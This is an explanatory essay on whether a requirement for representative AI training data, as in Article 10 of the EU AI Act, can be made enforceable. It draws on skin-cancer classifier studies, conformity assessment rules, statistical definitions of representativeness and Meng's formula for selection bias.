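# Can the representativeness of training data be written into enforceable regulation?

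## What representative training data means and why regulators ask for it

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples. Developers collect records, such as photographs, loan files or job applications, and software extracts patterns from them that it later applies to new cases. In the loosest sense, training data is representative when it resembles the target population, meaning the people or cases the system will be used on. The word also has several stricter senses that conflict with one another, but lawmakers have still put it into statutes. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which are those used for listed purposes such as hiring or credit, or in regulated products. *Article 10* of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the data used to develop such a system to be "sufficiently representative". This is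 a data-level rule, because it governs the contents or composition of a data set rather than the resulting model.

### How a model learns from data

A classifier might receive a photograph of a mole and return a score for how likely the mole is to be cancer. It starts as a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with arbitrary values. During training, software feeds it a photograph with a known answer, compares its score with that answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this for every photograph, usually many times. Nobody writes down what a melanoma looks like, so everything the finished model can do comes from the examples and the answers attached to them, which developers call labels.

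Article 3 of the European Commission's text defines three kinds of data. Developers use training data to fit a model's learnable parameters. They use validation data to tune settings that training does not adjust, such as how long to train. Training for too long produces overfitting, where the model reproduces quirks of its examples that do not hold elsewhere. Testing data is for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. Article 10 covers all three kinds.

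The way a model learns can also make it perform poorly on a scarce group. Training reduces the average error over all the examples. If one group of patients supplies three photographs in every hundred, a model can misjudge most of them with little effect on the average, and nearly every adjustment improves its fit to the other ninety-seven. The review *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* reports that the resulting model favours the majority and loses accuracy on the minority. Developers can counter this by giving the rare photographs extra weight, but weighting does not add variety, and a few dozen pictures will not cover the ways a disease can look on that group's skin.

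A model does not always perform worse on a group with few training images. If a disease looks much the same on everyone, what the model learned from the majority also applies to that group. Developers therefore need to test whether the model does worse on the group, but they often mislead themselves in how they test. They usually pool all the images and set aside a random portion for testing, so a group that is rare in the pool is also rare in the test, and errors on that group barely change the overall score.

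### A gap in skin-cancer detection

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built a test that could expose such a gap. They collected 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics of skin lesions that had been biopsied to establish whether they were malignant. Of these, 207 came from patients with dark skin (types V and VI on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use for skin tone). The team matched them by diagnosis, age, sex and date with 208 photographs from patients with light skin (types I and II), which makes it unlikely that one group had harder cases.

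The researchers tested three classifiers, including DeepDerm, which they built with the data and settings of an earlier, well-known system. Its training images came mostly from white patients. On its own test set, a random fifth of the pooled images, DeepDerm reached an ROC-AUC of 0.88. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly picked malignant lesion higher than a randomly picked benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the Stanford photographs it fell to 0.56. The gap between groups is clearer in sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model catches. A buyer who saw only the 0.88 would not have known that sensitivity was 0.69 on light skin and 0.23 on dark skin, or about 34 of 49 cancers against 11 of 48.

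Uncommon diseases also contributed to the fall. The Stanford set contained some that the original training data largely lacked, and removing them raised DeepDerm's ROC-AUC to 0.64, still far below 0.88. The difference between light and dark skin persisted among the common diseases. Labels may be another cause. Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs by eye identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark, and developers often use such judgments as the correct answers in training. A data set could therefore include plenty of photographs of dark skin and still train a model on wrong diagnoses, which counting the photographs would not reveal.

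The best evidence that the make-up of the data mattered is that the gap closed when the team fine-tuned DeepDerm, which means that they continued its training on the new photographs. Its ROC-AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, whereas training methods designed to make a model fairer had not narrowed the gap when applied to the old data. The score on light skin rose too, from 0.61, so part of the gain probably came from learning what a smartphone photograph taken in a clinic looks like. The new set also held equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients by design, whatever their shares among the people Stanford treats. The experiment therefore shows that adding photographs of the neglected group can help, but not that matching the population's proportions would have been enough or was the right aim.

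The problem is mismatch between the training data and the patients, and it can run in other directions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin that performed poorly on white American patients. The gap on darker skin also remains. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found a score of 0.89 for types I to III against 0.82 for types IV to VI. That difference is much milder than DeepDerm's failure, but a hospital with many dark-skinned patients would still want to know about it before buying a diagnostic tool.

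### What legislators hope to gain

A patient whose melanoma the software misses may find out months later or never, and that one case can't show that the software fails more often on skin like theirs. The pattern appears only when someone gathers many cases and sorts them by group. Legislators who wait for complaints will therefore wait a long time, and a rule about the data appeals to them because it applies earlier. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act described mandatory requirements that a high-risk system must meet before it reaches the market. It presented the requirements on the design and quality of data sets as a complement to existing discrimination law, intended to minimise the risk of discrimination by algorithms. Redress is still available for harm that the requirements fail to prevent.

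The legislators gave their reasons for the final text in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 67*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, connects good data with a system that performs as intended, works safely and does not become a source of unlawful discrimination. It also singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. For example, if a skin cancer classifier seldom flags lesions on dark skin, doctors will send fewer of those patients for biopsy, fewer confirmed cancers on dark skin will enter the records, and the next model will have even less to learn from. An early check on the data could interrupt that cycle, while a lawsuit some years later would come after the cycle had repeated several times.

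Regulators also hope that data requirements will make systems easier to inspect. A model's parameters are numbers without individual meaning, so reading them tells an official almost nothing about how the model treats women over 60, whereas an official can open, sample and count the records in a data set. The Commission expected the new duties on documentation and traceability to make audits easier, and the enforcement powers reflect that. *Article 74* of the European Commission's text gives the national authorities that police the market full access to a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data sets, where this is relevant and necessary to their task. To get source code, they must give reasons for the request, and they must first have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The Act defines the provider as whoever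 develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

Anyone other than the authorities is in a weaker position. Article 74 does not help a hospital choosing between two products, or a patients' group that suspects a problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that to judge how representative a data set is, an auditor needs either all of it or a sufficiently large random sample, and that existing policy often requires neither.

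To find out how many people of each ethnicity a data set contains, someone must record or infer their ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as a special category of data and in principle protects from processing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, treats the detection and correction of bias as a substantial public interest and allows such processing in exceptional cases under strict safeguards. The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with deadlines now in 2027 and 2028 according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason, which the legislators acknowledge, is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. So nobody has yet had to satisfy Article 10, and any judgment of how well it works must for now rest on its wording and on experience with comparable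 rules.

### Five conditions for an enforceable rule

A good reason for a rule does not make the rule enforceable. A speed limit is enforceable because everyone knows which road it covers and the maximum speed in kilometres per hour, and because a police officer with a radar gun can check a driver's speed without relying on the driver's word and issue a fine. A rule on training data needs equivalents of these features.

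1. A defined target. The rule, or a document that it makes binding, must fix whom the data should represent, in which places and at what time. Otherwise a provider can look at the data it already has and name whatever population happens to fit.
2. A measurable quantity. Two competent people who apply the rule to the same data should arrive at the same number. "Diverse" and "balanced" do not qualify until somebody specifies what to count and how.
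3. A threshold. There must be a value that separates a pass from a failure, or at least a method for setting that value before anyone looks at the result.
4. A way for an outsider to verify the result. Someone other than the provider must be able to reproduce the number from evidence, without taking the provider's word for it. This takes access to the data, but also reliable labels for group membership and an independent source on the target population.
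5. A consequence. Something must follow from a failure, whether a fine, a bar on sale, a narrower permitted use or a duty to repair the data within a set time.

The five conditions depend on one another. A threshold is meaningless without a quantity to apply it to, and an inspector cannot verify that data match a population nobody has defined. A rule that fails one condition may still do some good. For example, a bare duty to describe one's data can prompt a developer to notice that a group is missing. But an authority cannot use such a rule to prove a breach against a provider who disputes it. A more awkward possibility is that a rule meets all five conditions but measures something that makes little difference to patients.

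### An invented skin-lesion classifier

A made-up example helps show what each condition requires. A provider plans to sell clinics a tool that classifies a skin lesion as probably malignant or not from a photograph. The tool is meant for adults, who fall into three groups by skin tone in this example. The provider has 10,000 training images.

| Skin tone | Share of the adults for whom the classifier is meant | Training images |
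|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 7,500 |
| Medium | 30% | 2,300 |
| Dark | 10% | 200 |

The example makes the inspector's job easier than usual, because every image is labelled for skin tone. Such labels are rare in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an examination of existing data sets in which only 2.1% of images had one. The table does not show how many of the 200 photographs of dark skin were of cancers, how old the patients were, which cameras were used, or whether the diagnoses came from biopsies or from looking at images on a screen. An official with only these six figures would have to decide whether the data is representative enough and justify that decision to the provider's lawyers.

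Can a legislature require representative training data in terms that an inspector could enforce against this provider, and would patients with dark skin get better diagnoses if it did? The first step is to establish what Article 10 already settles. A drafter must then define the population, choose a measure, and set a threshold and a consequence for missing it. Next, an inspector has to check the provider's claim, and the provider may be tempted to satisfy the measure without improving the data. The question after that is whether a model trained on data that passes treats each group better, first for predictive models like this classifier and then for language models, whose target population is much harder to name. The answer helps decide whether to regulate the data at all or to rely on rules about how developers work and what results their systems produce.

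## What the EU AI Act requires of training data

Article 10(2) lists practices that a provider must follow while gathering and preparing data. Article 10(3) and (4) set requirements for the finished data sets in four sentences. The first, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and without errors, all judged "in view of the intended purpose". An inspector who objects to the make-up of a data set must base the objection on those four sentences.

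### The wording, phrase by phrase

Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". A data set therefore need not mirror the target population exactly, but it can fall so far short that the provider may not sell the system. Article 10 sets no threshold and no unit for measuring one. In the invented classifier's training set, 2% of the images show dark skin, while 10% of the adults the tool is for have dark skin. The wording allows two readings of this gap. If "representative" means matching the population share, a set of 10,000 images should include 1,000 of dark skin, and the provider has only 200. If it means having enough examples to learn from, 200 might be plenty or 1,000 might be too few, regardless of the population share.

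The next sentence requires "appropriate statistical properties", which widens the duty beyond shares. These could include the number of records, the spread of ages, the proportion of malignant lesions, or how often two traits occur together, but the Act doesn't name any of them. The properties must suit the "persons or groups of persons" the system is for, so the provider cannot answer a complaint about dark skin by pointing to the quality of the 10,000 images as a whole. The Act is less clear about which groups count. Skin tone is an obvious one for a skin-lesion tool, but a provider could reasonably stop there or go on to age, sex and every combination of the three. Recital 67 mentions racial and ethnic groups as examples of vulnerable groups but gives no complete list.

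"To the best extent possible" qualifies only "free of errors and complete", not "sufficiently representative". On a literal reading, then, a provider who cannot find more photographs of dark skin cannot use the excuse that it did its best. A lawyer could still argue that a data set is complete only if every relevant group appears in it, so the provider has to correct a missing group only as far as possible. That argument fails if "complete" just means that no record has blank fields. It is also unclear whose abilities determine what is possible. A hospital network could attach a biopsy result to every image, while a start-up that buys its photographs may have no way to do so.

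The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" ties the data to a target population, but the provider chooses the purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which refers to the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the instructions restrict the classifier to light and medium skin, the shortage of dark-skin photographs no longer matters under Article 10. The provider then cannot advertise the tool for every adult, because advertisements also help define the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional characteristics of the place of use, as far as the purpose requires. Photographs that specialists took with hospital cameras in Sweden would be a weak basis for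 a smartphone tool in Portuguese village surgeries.

One provision lets a provider meet these requirements with a single data set or a combination of several. This is useful for pooling collections from different hospitals, each unrepresentative in its own way, but the provision does not limit which sets a provider may combine. Suppose the classifier's testing set holds 2,000 images, 1,000 of them of dark skin. The training and testing data together then contain 1,200 photographs of dark skin among 12,000, which matches the 10% found in the population, but the model has learned from only 200 of them. An inspector would object that this defeats the rule's purpose, and a court would probably agree, but the rule's wording plausibly allows it.

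The practices in paragraph 2 are easier to check, because an inspector can establish whether anybody looked for bias far more easily than whether 200 photographs are enough. A provider must attend to where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and what it is assumed to measure. The provider must assess whether it has enough suitable data, examine the data for bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any bias it finds. Article 4a allows some use of sensitive data for this purpose. The provider must also identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For a system that does not learn from data, such as one that runs on hand-written rules, Article 10 covers only the testing data.

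### How the wording softened

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much stricter, requiring data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" without qualification. In 2022, the computer scientist Farhana Ferdousi Liza collected some of the objections in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fiazza had written that nobody yet knew how to satisfy the requirement, especially in medical robotics, where the data would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Ebers and colleagues thought the rule could not be enforced in practice and feared that it would hold back innovation.

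Liza's own argument concerned a related duty, to assess in advance how much data a system needs. Older theory predicts that a model with more parameters than training examples will overfit. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image classifiers, often have more parameters than examples and perform well anyway, and researchers cannot fully explain why. No theory therefore gives the number of examples a new task requires, and developers rely on rules of thumb, such as some multiple of the number of categories or input features. Liza concluded that anyone can claim to have the right quantity of data, because there is no agreed way to check.

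That argument is right about calculation in advance, but a provider can also experiment. It can train the classifier on 200, then 400, then 800 photographs of dark skin and see when adding more stops improving its accuracy on that group. The final text leaves more room for this because it no longer requires the assessment of quantity to be "prior".

In 2023 the European Parliament's amendments to the main requirement called for data that was "relevant, sufficiently representative, [and] appropriately vetted for errors", as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts. Providers can vet a large data set for errors, but they cannot make it free of them. The final text kept "sufficiently" and went back to requiring data free of errors, but only as far as possible.

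These changes answered the complaint that no real data set could comply, but they also made a breach harder to prove. Under the 2021 wording, a single mislabelled photograph would have been enough to prove one. An authority must now show that the provider could have done better, or that its data was not representative enough, and there is no agreed method for showing either. The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 still describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", so a provider who reads only the summary could think that the 2021 rule became law.

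### Who checks before the system goes on sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns different procedures to different kinds of system.

For most uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit and education, the provider assesses itself. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and checks its own technical documentation against the requirements. No outsider has to see the data before the system reaches the market. The Commission may later introduce outside assessment for these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works.

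Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own compliance only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

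The invented classifier would follow a different route because it is a medical device. Its provider would use the assessment procedure in the EU's medical device law, which generally requires a notified body for software that helps diagnose cancer. The Act makes its data requirements part of that assessment. Some rules from the Act's *Annex VII* also apply. They let the notified body see the data sets where it needs to, and if a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. This is the Act's most specific remedy for bad data. Hiring tools get no such check, although one of the legislators' main worries was that they might discriminate.

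Recital 67 allows providers to meet the data governance requirements through third parties that offer certified compliance services, including verification of data governance and data set integrity. The provider would still have to satisfy the Act's data requirements.

### Standards and the presumption of compliance

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. A standard on data sets would therefore largely decide what "sufficiently representative" means in practice, although experts on standards committees draft it, not legislators.

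CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have two draft standards that bear directly on Article 10. The draft prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of data sets, and prEN 18283 covers how to measure and manage bias. As drafts, they give no presumption of conformity. A published technical report, described in iTeh's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, surveys existing standards on data quality and the links among them, but sets no requirements for compliance.

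The law firm Cobalt reported in 2026 that the harmonised standards and the Commission's guidelines on applying the Act were still in development. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the data rule in Article 10. The EU's July 2026 regulation amending the Act sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law, but no deadline for guidelines on Article 10.

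Even a finished standard might not set a minimum share or count, because it would have to cover hiring software, exam marking and medical devices, and no single figure suits all of them. The drafters are more likely to prescribe a method by which each provider sets and justifies its own minimum. That could still satisfy the third of the five conditions if the method requires the provider to commit to a figure before counting.

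Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflects the setting of its intended use is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). The legislators' explanation, in DATUREX's *Recital 122*, treats this presumption as separate from the one that standards provide, so a provider can rely on it while the standards are missing. It helps little, because the provider must first show that the data reflects the setting, which is nearly what paragraph 4 requires anyway. It also does not cover paragraph 3. A classifier trained on photographs from Madrid clinics and sold to Madrid clinics would qualify for the presumption but could still have been trained on too few photographs of dark skin.

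### Why the start date moved

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products under EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Euronews (2025) reported that it would affect tools that analyse CVs, evaluate exams and assess loan applications. According to the industry association Leaseurope, the Commission wanted the start date for the listed uses to depend on when standards and common specifications were in place, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date.

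The Parliament and the Council of national governments chose fixed dates instead. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, including the classifier. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow appointment of national authorities. It also warns that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly, and that authorities in different countries might interpret the rules differently.

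The legislators postponed all the high-risk duties, so the delay does not single out Article 10. It does show that they did not expect providers to comply at reasonable cost from the wording alone. Because the date is fixed, the duty will begin whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, providers will have to interpret "sufficiently representative" themselves, and every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body unless common specifications are issued instead.

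Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, stresses that the underlying duties stay the same, and paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 did come through the amendment word for word. Other changes could still narrow its reach, especially for products:

- The Commission may limit the application of Article 10, among other requirements, to products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection. It must specify the cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the data rule would reach the classifier.
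- Systems already on the market when the duties begin stay outside them until their design changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of the classifier in July 2028, it can go on selling the same model with the same 200 photographs. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The second of these gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns. The amending regulation leaves open whether retraining a model on better data is a significant change of design. If it is, a provider who improves an old data set and retrains the model on it brings the system under the full duties.

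### Access and fines

Once the duties apply, the national authorities that police the market can demand the data itself, as the previous section described. Article 74, in the European Commission's text, also lets them access it remotely, for example through a software interface to the provider's servers, which matters for data sets too large or sensitive to copy. The medical device authority would normally be responsible for the classifier, and the financial supervisor for a bank's credit model. Their knowledge of patients or borrowers should help, but it does not make them experts in sampling.

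The 2026 amendments clarified that public bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information and documentation through the market authority when they need it for their work. The authority must request it from the provider if necessary. An equality body could therefore learn how a provider examined its hiring data for bias.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, a provider who breaches its obligations, including the data requirements, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the 2026 amendments, to somewhat larger firms. For the same data set, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. The authority must weigh the number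 of people affected, the harm, and the provider's negligence and cooperation, and it may decide not to impose a fine.

Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority carry a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This fine may be easier to impose. To fine the classifier's provider for unrepresentative data, an authority must persuade a court that 200 photographs are too few, but if the provider told the authority that it had 1,000, the authority only needs to count them.

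The Commission's AI Office replaces the national authorities for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to obey, for instance by withholding information the Office has ordered it to supply.

### Article 10 against the five conditions

Article 10 meets the first condition, a defined target, reasonably well. The provider's instructions, advertisements and documentation establish whom the system is for, and an inspector can hold the provider to them. But the provider writes these itself, and Article 10 does not require the documents to state the population's make-up or the year it refers to.

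Article 10 does not specify a measurable quantity, the second condition, and so cannot meet the third, a threshold. Two competent inspectors could examine the classifier's data and disagree without either making a mistake, because one compared shares and the other checked whether the group had enough examples. A harmonised standard could supply both the quantity and the threshold without any change to the Act, so the missing standards matter more to the data rule than to a duty such as keeping records.

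The EU AI Act lets officials inspect a company's entire training set, a power few laws grant. But they can inspect only the data that exists. If a training set contains 10,000 images of patients and nobody recorded skin tone, for example, the inspector will have no skin tone labels to count. Article 10 requires the provider to look for bias, but it does not specify which traits to record or which reference data to use for comparison.

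Article 10 meets the fifth condition, since failure can lead to a fine, a refused certificate or an order to correct the system. The penalties are far more definite than the conduct that triggers them. Still, an authority could enforce the rule in clear cases. A provider that offers the classifier to all adults but has no photographs of dark skin would struggle to call its data sufficiently representative under any interpretation. A provider that never examined its data for bias has breached paragraph 2, whatever the data contains.

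The invented provider's 200 photographs fall between the clear cases. Courts have made legal terms like "reasonable" and "adequate" precise over time, but they need a steady supply of disputes to do so, and the exemption for systems already on the market will keep the early supply small. Until courts or standards settle the matter, an authority in one country could accept the 200 photographs while one in a neighbouring country fines the provider for the same data.

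## Defining the population that the data must represent

Whether 200 photographs of dark skin are enough depends first on what "representative" means, and statisticians have never settled on one meaning. In 1979 William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began a series of articles on how writers used the phrase "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, set out the six meanings that the two statisticians separated:

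- The writer vouches for the data and gives no reason.
- Nothing about a case made it more or less likely to enter the sample, as in a random draw.
- The sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion.
- A single case stands for its group because it is typical or ideal.
- The sample covers the population, with at least some cases from every relevant part.
- The phrase is a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later.

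A regulator can't enforce the first, and a typical patient doesn't help train a classifier that must handle unusual patients. The last depends entirely on the method described. That leaves random selection, the miniature (another name for proportional representation) and coverage.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new data sets at two large conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 claimed or aimed for coverage and only 25 used the idea of a miniature of the population, with some papers using both. Twelve asserted without support that their data was representative. One of these described questions drawn from Wikipedia as representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

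Data can also be called representative without matching any outside population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe algorithms that shrink a large data set to a "representative set", which stands for the original data and not necessarily for any population. A test portion chosen at random from a data set has the same limitation, as DeepDerm's failure on photographs from outside its own pool showed. Chasalow and Levy also cite researchers who call a data set "user-representative" when it has equal numbers from each subgroup. A provider could honestly use that term for data that an inspector expecting a miniature of the population would reject.

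### Proportional representation against coverage

If the classifier's provider could assemble 10,000 images from scratch, it might match the population's mix of skin tones or collect the same number of images for each tone.

| Skin tone | Share of adults | Existing set | Proportional set | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 7,500 | 6,000 | 3,334 |
| Medium | 30% | 2,300 | 3,000 | 3,333 |
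| Dark | 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 3,333 |

The equal set is far from proportional, with a share of dark skin 23 percentage points too high and a share of light skin 27 points too low. No share in the existing set is off by more than 15 points. A rule that only compared shares would therefore rate the existing set, with 200 photographs of dark skin, above the equal set, with 3,333. A coverage rule with a minimum of, say, 1,000 images per group would reverse that ranking. The proportional set would also pass the coverage rule, so proportionality and coverage conflict only when a group is small. A group that makes up 0.5% of adults gets 50 images in a proportional set of 10,000, far below the minimum.

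Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested how each choice affects predictions of income, using records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They started with 195,665 Californians, held back a fifth for testing, and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest. To make a miniature of the population, they sorted people into 54 groups by age band, sex and race, and drew from each group in proportion to its size. To get coverage, they gave people whose records had few close neighbours in the data a higher chance of selection. They fitted the same kind of linear model to each sample, using nine facts about each person, including age, education, race and hours worked. They repeated the process five times, testing on a different fifth each time.

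The miniature did better on the Californians held back for testing, with an average squared error of 0.792 on the logarithm of income, against 0.832 for the coverage sample. A model trained on all 156,532 available records had an error of 0.791, so five times as much data of the same make-up barely reduced the error. When the researchers applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample gave the better model in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average. Training on Massachusetts instead produced the same pattern.

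The coverage sample also narrowed the gap between the incomes predicted for White people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the Californian data. The researchers' measure of that gap was 0.24 for the miniature and 0.16 for the coverage sample. This is weaker evidence for coverage than it looks, because predictions can be similar for two groups without being accurate for each. A linear model also applies one set of coefficients to everybody, and I expect a flexible image classifier to have less need to sacrifice one group's accuracy for another's.

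The experiment supports requiring proportional shares when a system will serve the same population that its data describes and the average result matters most. It supports requiring coverage when the system will be used on other populations, or when errors on a small group matter as much as errors on a large one. Both reasons for coverage apply to a skin-cancer tool sold across the EU. The mix of skin tones differs from country to country, so a data set that matched the Union as a whole might not match any member state.

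### Whose cases, and at what date

A coverage rule needs a list of groups and a proportional rule needs each group's share, so both depend on who belongs to the population. Article 10 refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which for the classifier means the patients in the photographs rather than the doctors who operate it. The population could still be either all the adults the tool is for or only those who now come to clinics with a suspicious mole. If patients with dark skin are seldom referred, few of them will be among the clinic visitors, and data that matches those visitors will underrepresent them too.

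Chasalow and Levy discuss a similar choice in debates about who should help design public systems, where writers often have in mind an "affected population" with direct experience of the system. For a face-recognition camera at a station, that would include the people on the watch list and every passer-by whom the software might mistake for a suspect. Since the rule is meant to prevent harm, it makes sense for the data to represent everyone whom an error could hurt. For the classifier, that means all the adults it is intended for, including those who rarely see a dermatologist today.

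The population also needs a date, because the data describes the past and the system will be used in the future. Chasalow and Levy retell a dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers relied on death rates from the 1870 census and other sources. Their opponents replied that, because slavery had ended, those figures did not predict future death rates, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures showed. A data-level rule can address the first objection by setting a reference year and a deadline for the provider to repeat the comparison, but it cannot address the second, which is a matter for discrimination law.

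### Which traits, and how many combinations

No sample can match a population on every trait. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent all of humanity. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the only perfect congress turns out to be the world itself. Somebody has to choose which traits to match, and competent people choose differently. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao 2020) compares three national mental health surveys. The American team adjusted its results to match the population on sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and whether people lived in towns. The German team used sex, age, marital status and employment, and the Australian team made no such adjustment.

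A trait can belong in the definition of the population because it affects the outcome or because it matters socially or legally. For the classifier, skin tone meets both criteria, while camera type meets only the first. Letting whoever holds the data choose the traits is risky, because a provider with 200 photographs of dark skin has an obvious reason to list only age and sex. In the 1920s, the sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their study *Middletown* partly because they wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left the city's Black residents out of their results.

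The choice of traits also depends on reference data, the outside source that gives the population's make-up. Zhao notes that the American team matched its sample to a government health survey instead of the census because the survey recorded more traits. Censuses count people by age and sex but seldom by skin tone, so the 10% in the invented example would need a source that both the provider and the inspector accept. A coverage rule is less demanding here because it requires a skin-tone label on each image but not the share of adults who have dark skin.

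The number of cells grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Three skin tones, two sexes and five age bands make 30 cells. If the 200 photographs of dark skin are spread evenly over their ten cells, each cell has 20, and if one lesion in ten is malignant, two of those show cancer. Separating malignant from benign lesions doubles the number of cells to 60, and four types of camera raise it to 240. Even if the provider could spread all 10,000 images evenly, each cell would have about 42.

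In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, an analysis of the AI Act that also uses melanoma detection as its example, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) warn against matching the data to the population one trait at a time. Matching sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together takes a very large data set, and developers who settle for an approximate match often keep each trait's overall share but lose the combinations. For example, a set with 1,000 images of dark-skinned men, 4,000 of lighter-skinned men and 5,000 of lighter-skinned women is half women and 10% dark-skinned, but includes no dark-skinned women.

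A workable rule would set a minimum count for each of a few combinations of traits and require the remaining traits to be checked one at a time. It should also specify the unit being counted, such as patients or images. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that several images may come from one patient, and 200 photographs of 40 people vary much less than 200 photographs of 200 people.

### Why a data set cannot prove its own representativeness

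Even if the provider does all this and every listed trait matches, the data could still mislead, because the people in it may differ from the people left out in ways that nobody recorded. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to an election poll and predicted that Alfred Landon would win the US presidency with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. Zhao notes that writers still dispute whether the magazine asked the wrong people or the wrong people answered.

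Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this kind of error. Take a population in which each person has some value G, such as 1 for a supporter of a candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for people outside it, and let f be the share of the population in the data. Then:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

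Here ρ is the correlation between R and G, which measures how strongly being in the data is associated with the value of interest. The middle term shrinks as the data covers more of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which measures how much people differ in that value. To derive the formula, start with the error, which equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of R and G. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term. The formula holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are true.

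Meng applied this formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He imagined that all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He took the correlation between supporting Trump and answering from a real survey whose answers he could compare with the votes cast. It was about −0.005, because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. In an evenly split electorate, that corresponds to 0.95% of his supporters answering and 1.05% of everyone else. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has the same typical error (0.5/√400), so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones, although the usual calculation would put their margin of error below a tenth of a point.

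Nobody can calculate ρ from the data set alone, because everyone in it has R = 1 and a correlation also requires people with R = 0. Meng could calculate ρ only because an election eventually reveals the true average. Weighting the answers often reduces the error, but the weights are based on recorded traits, and Meng finds no realistic prospect that they will remove the correlation in a large population.

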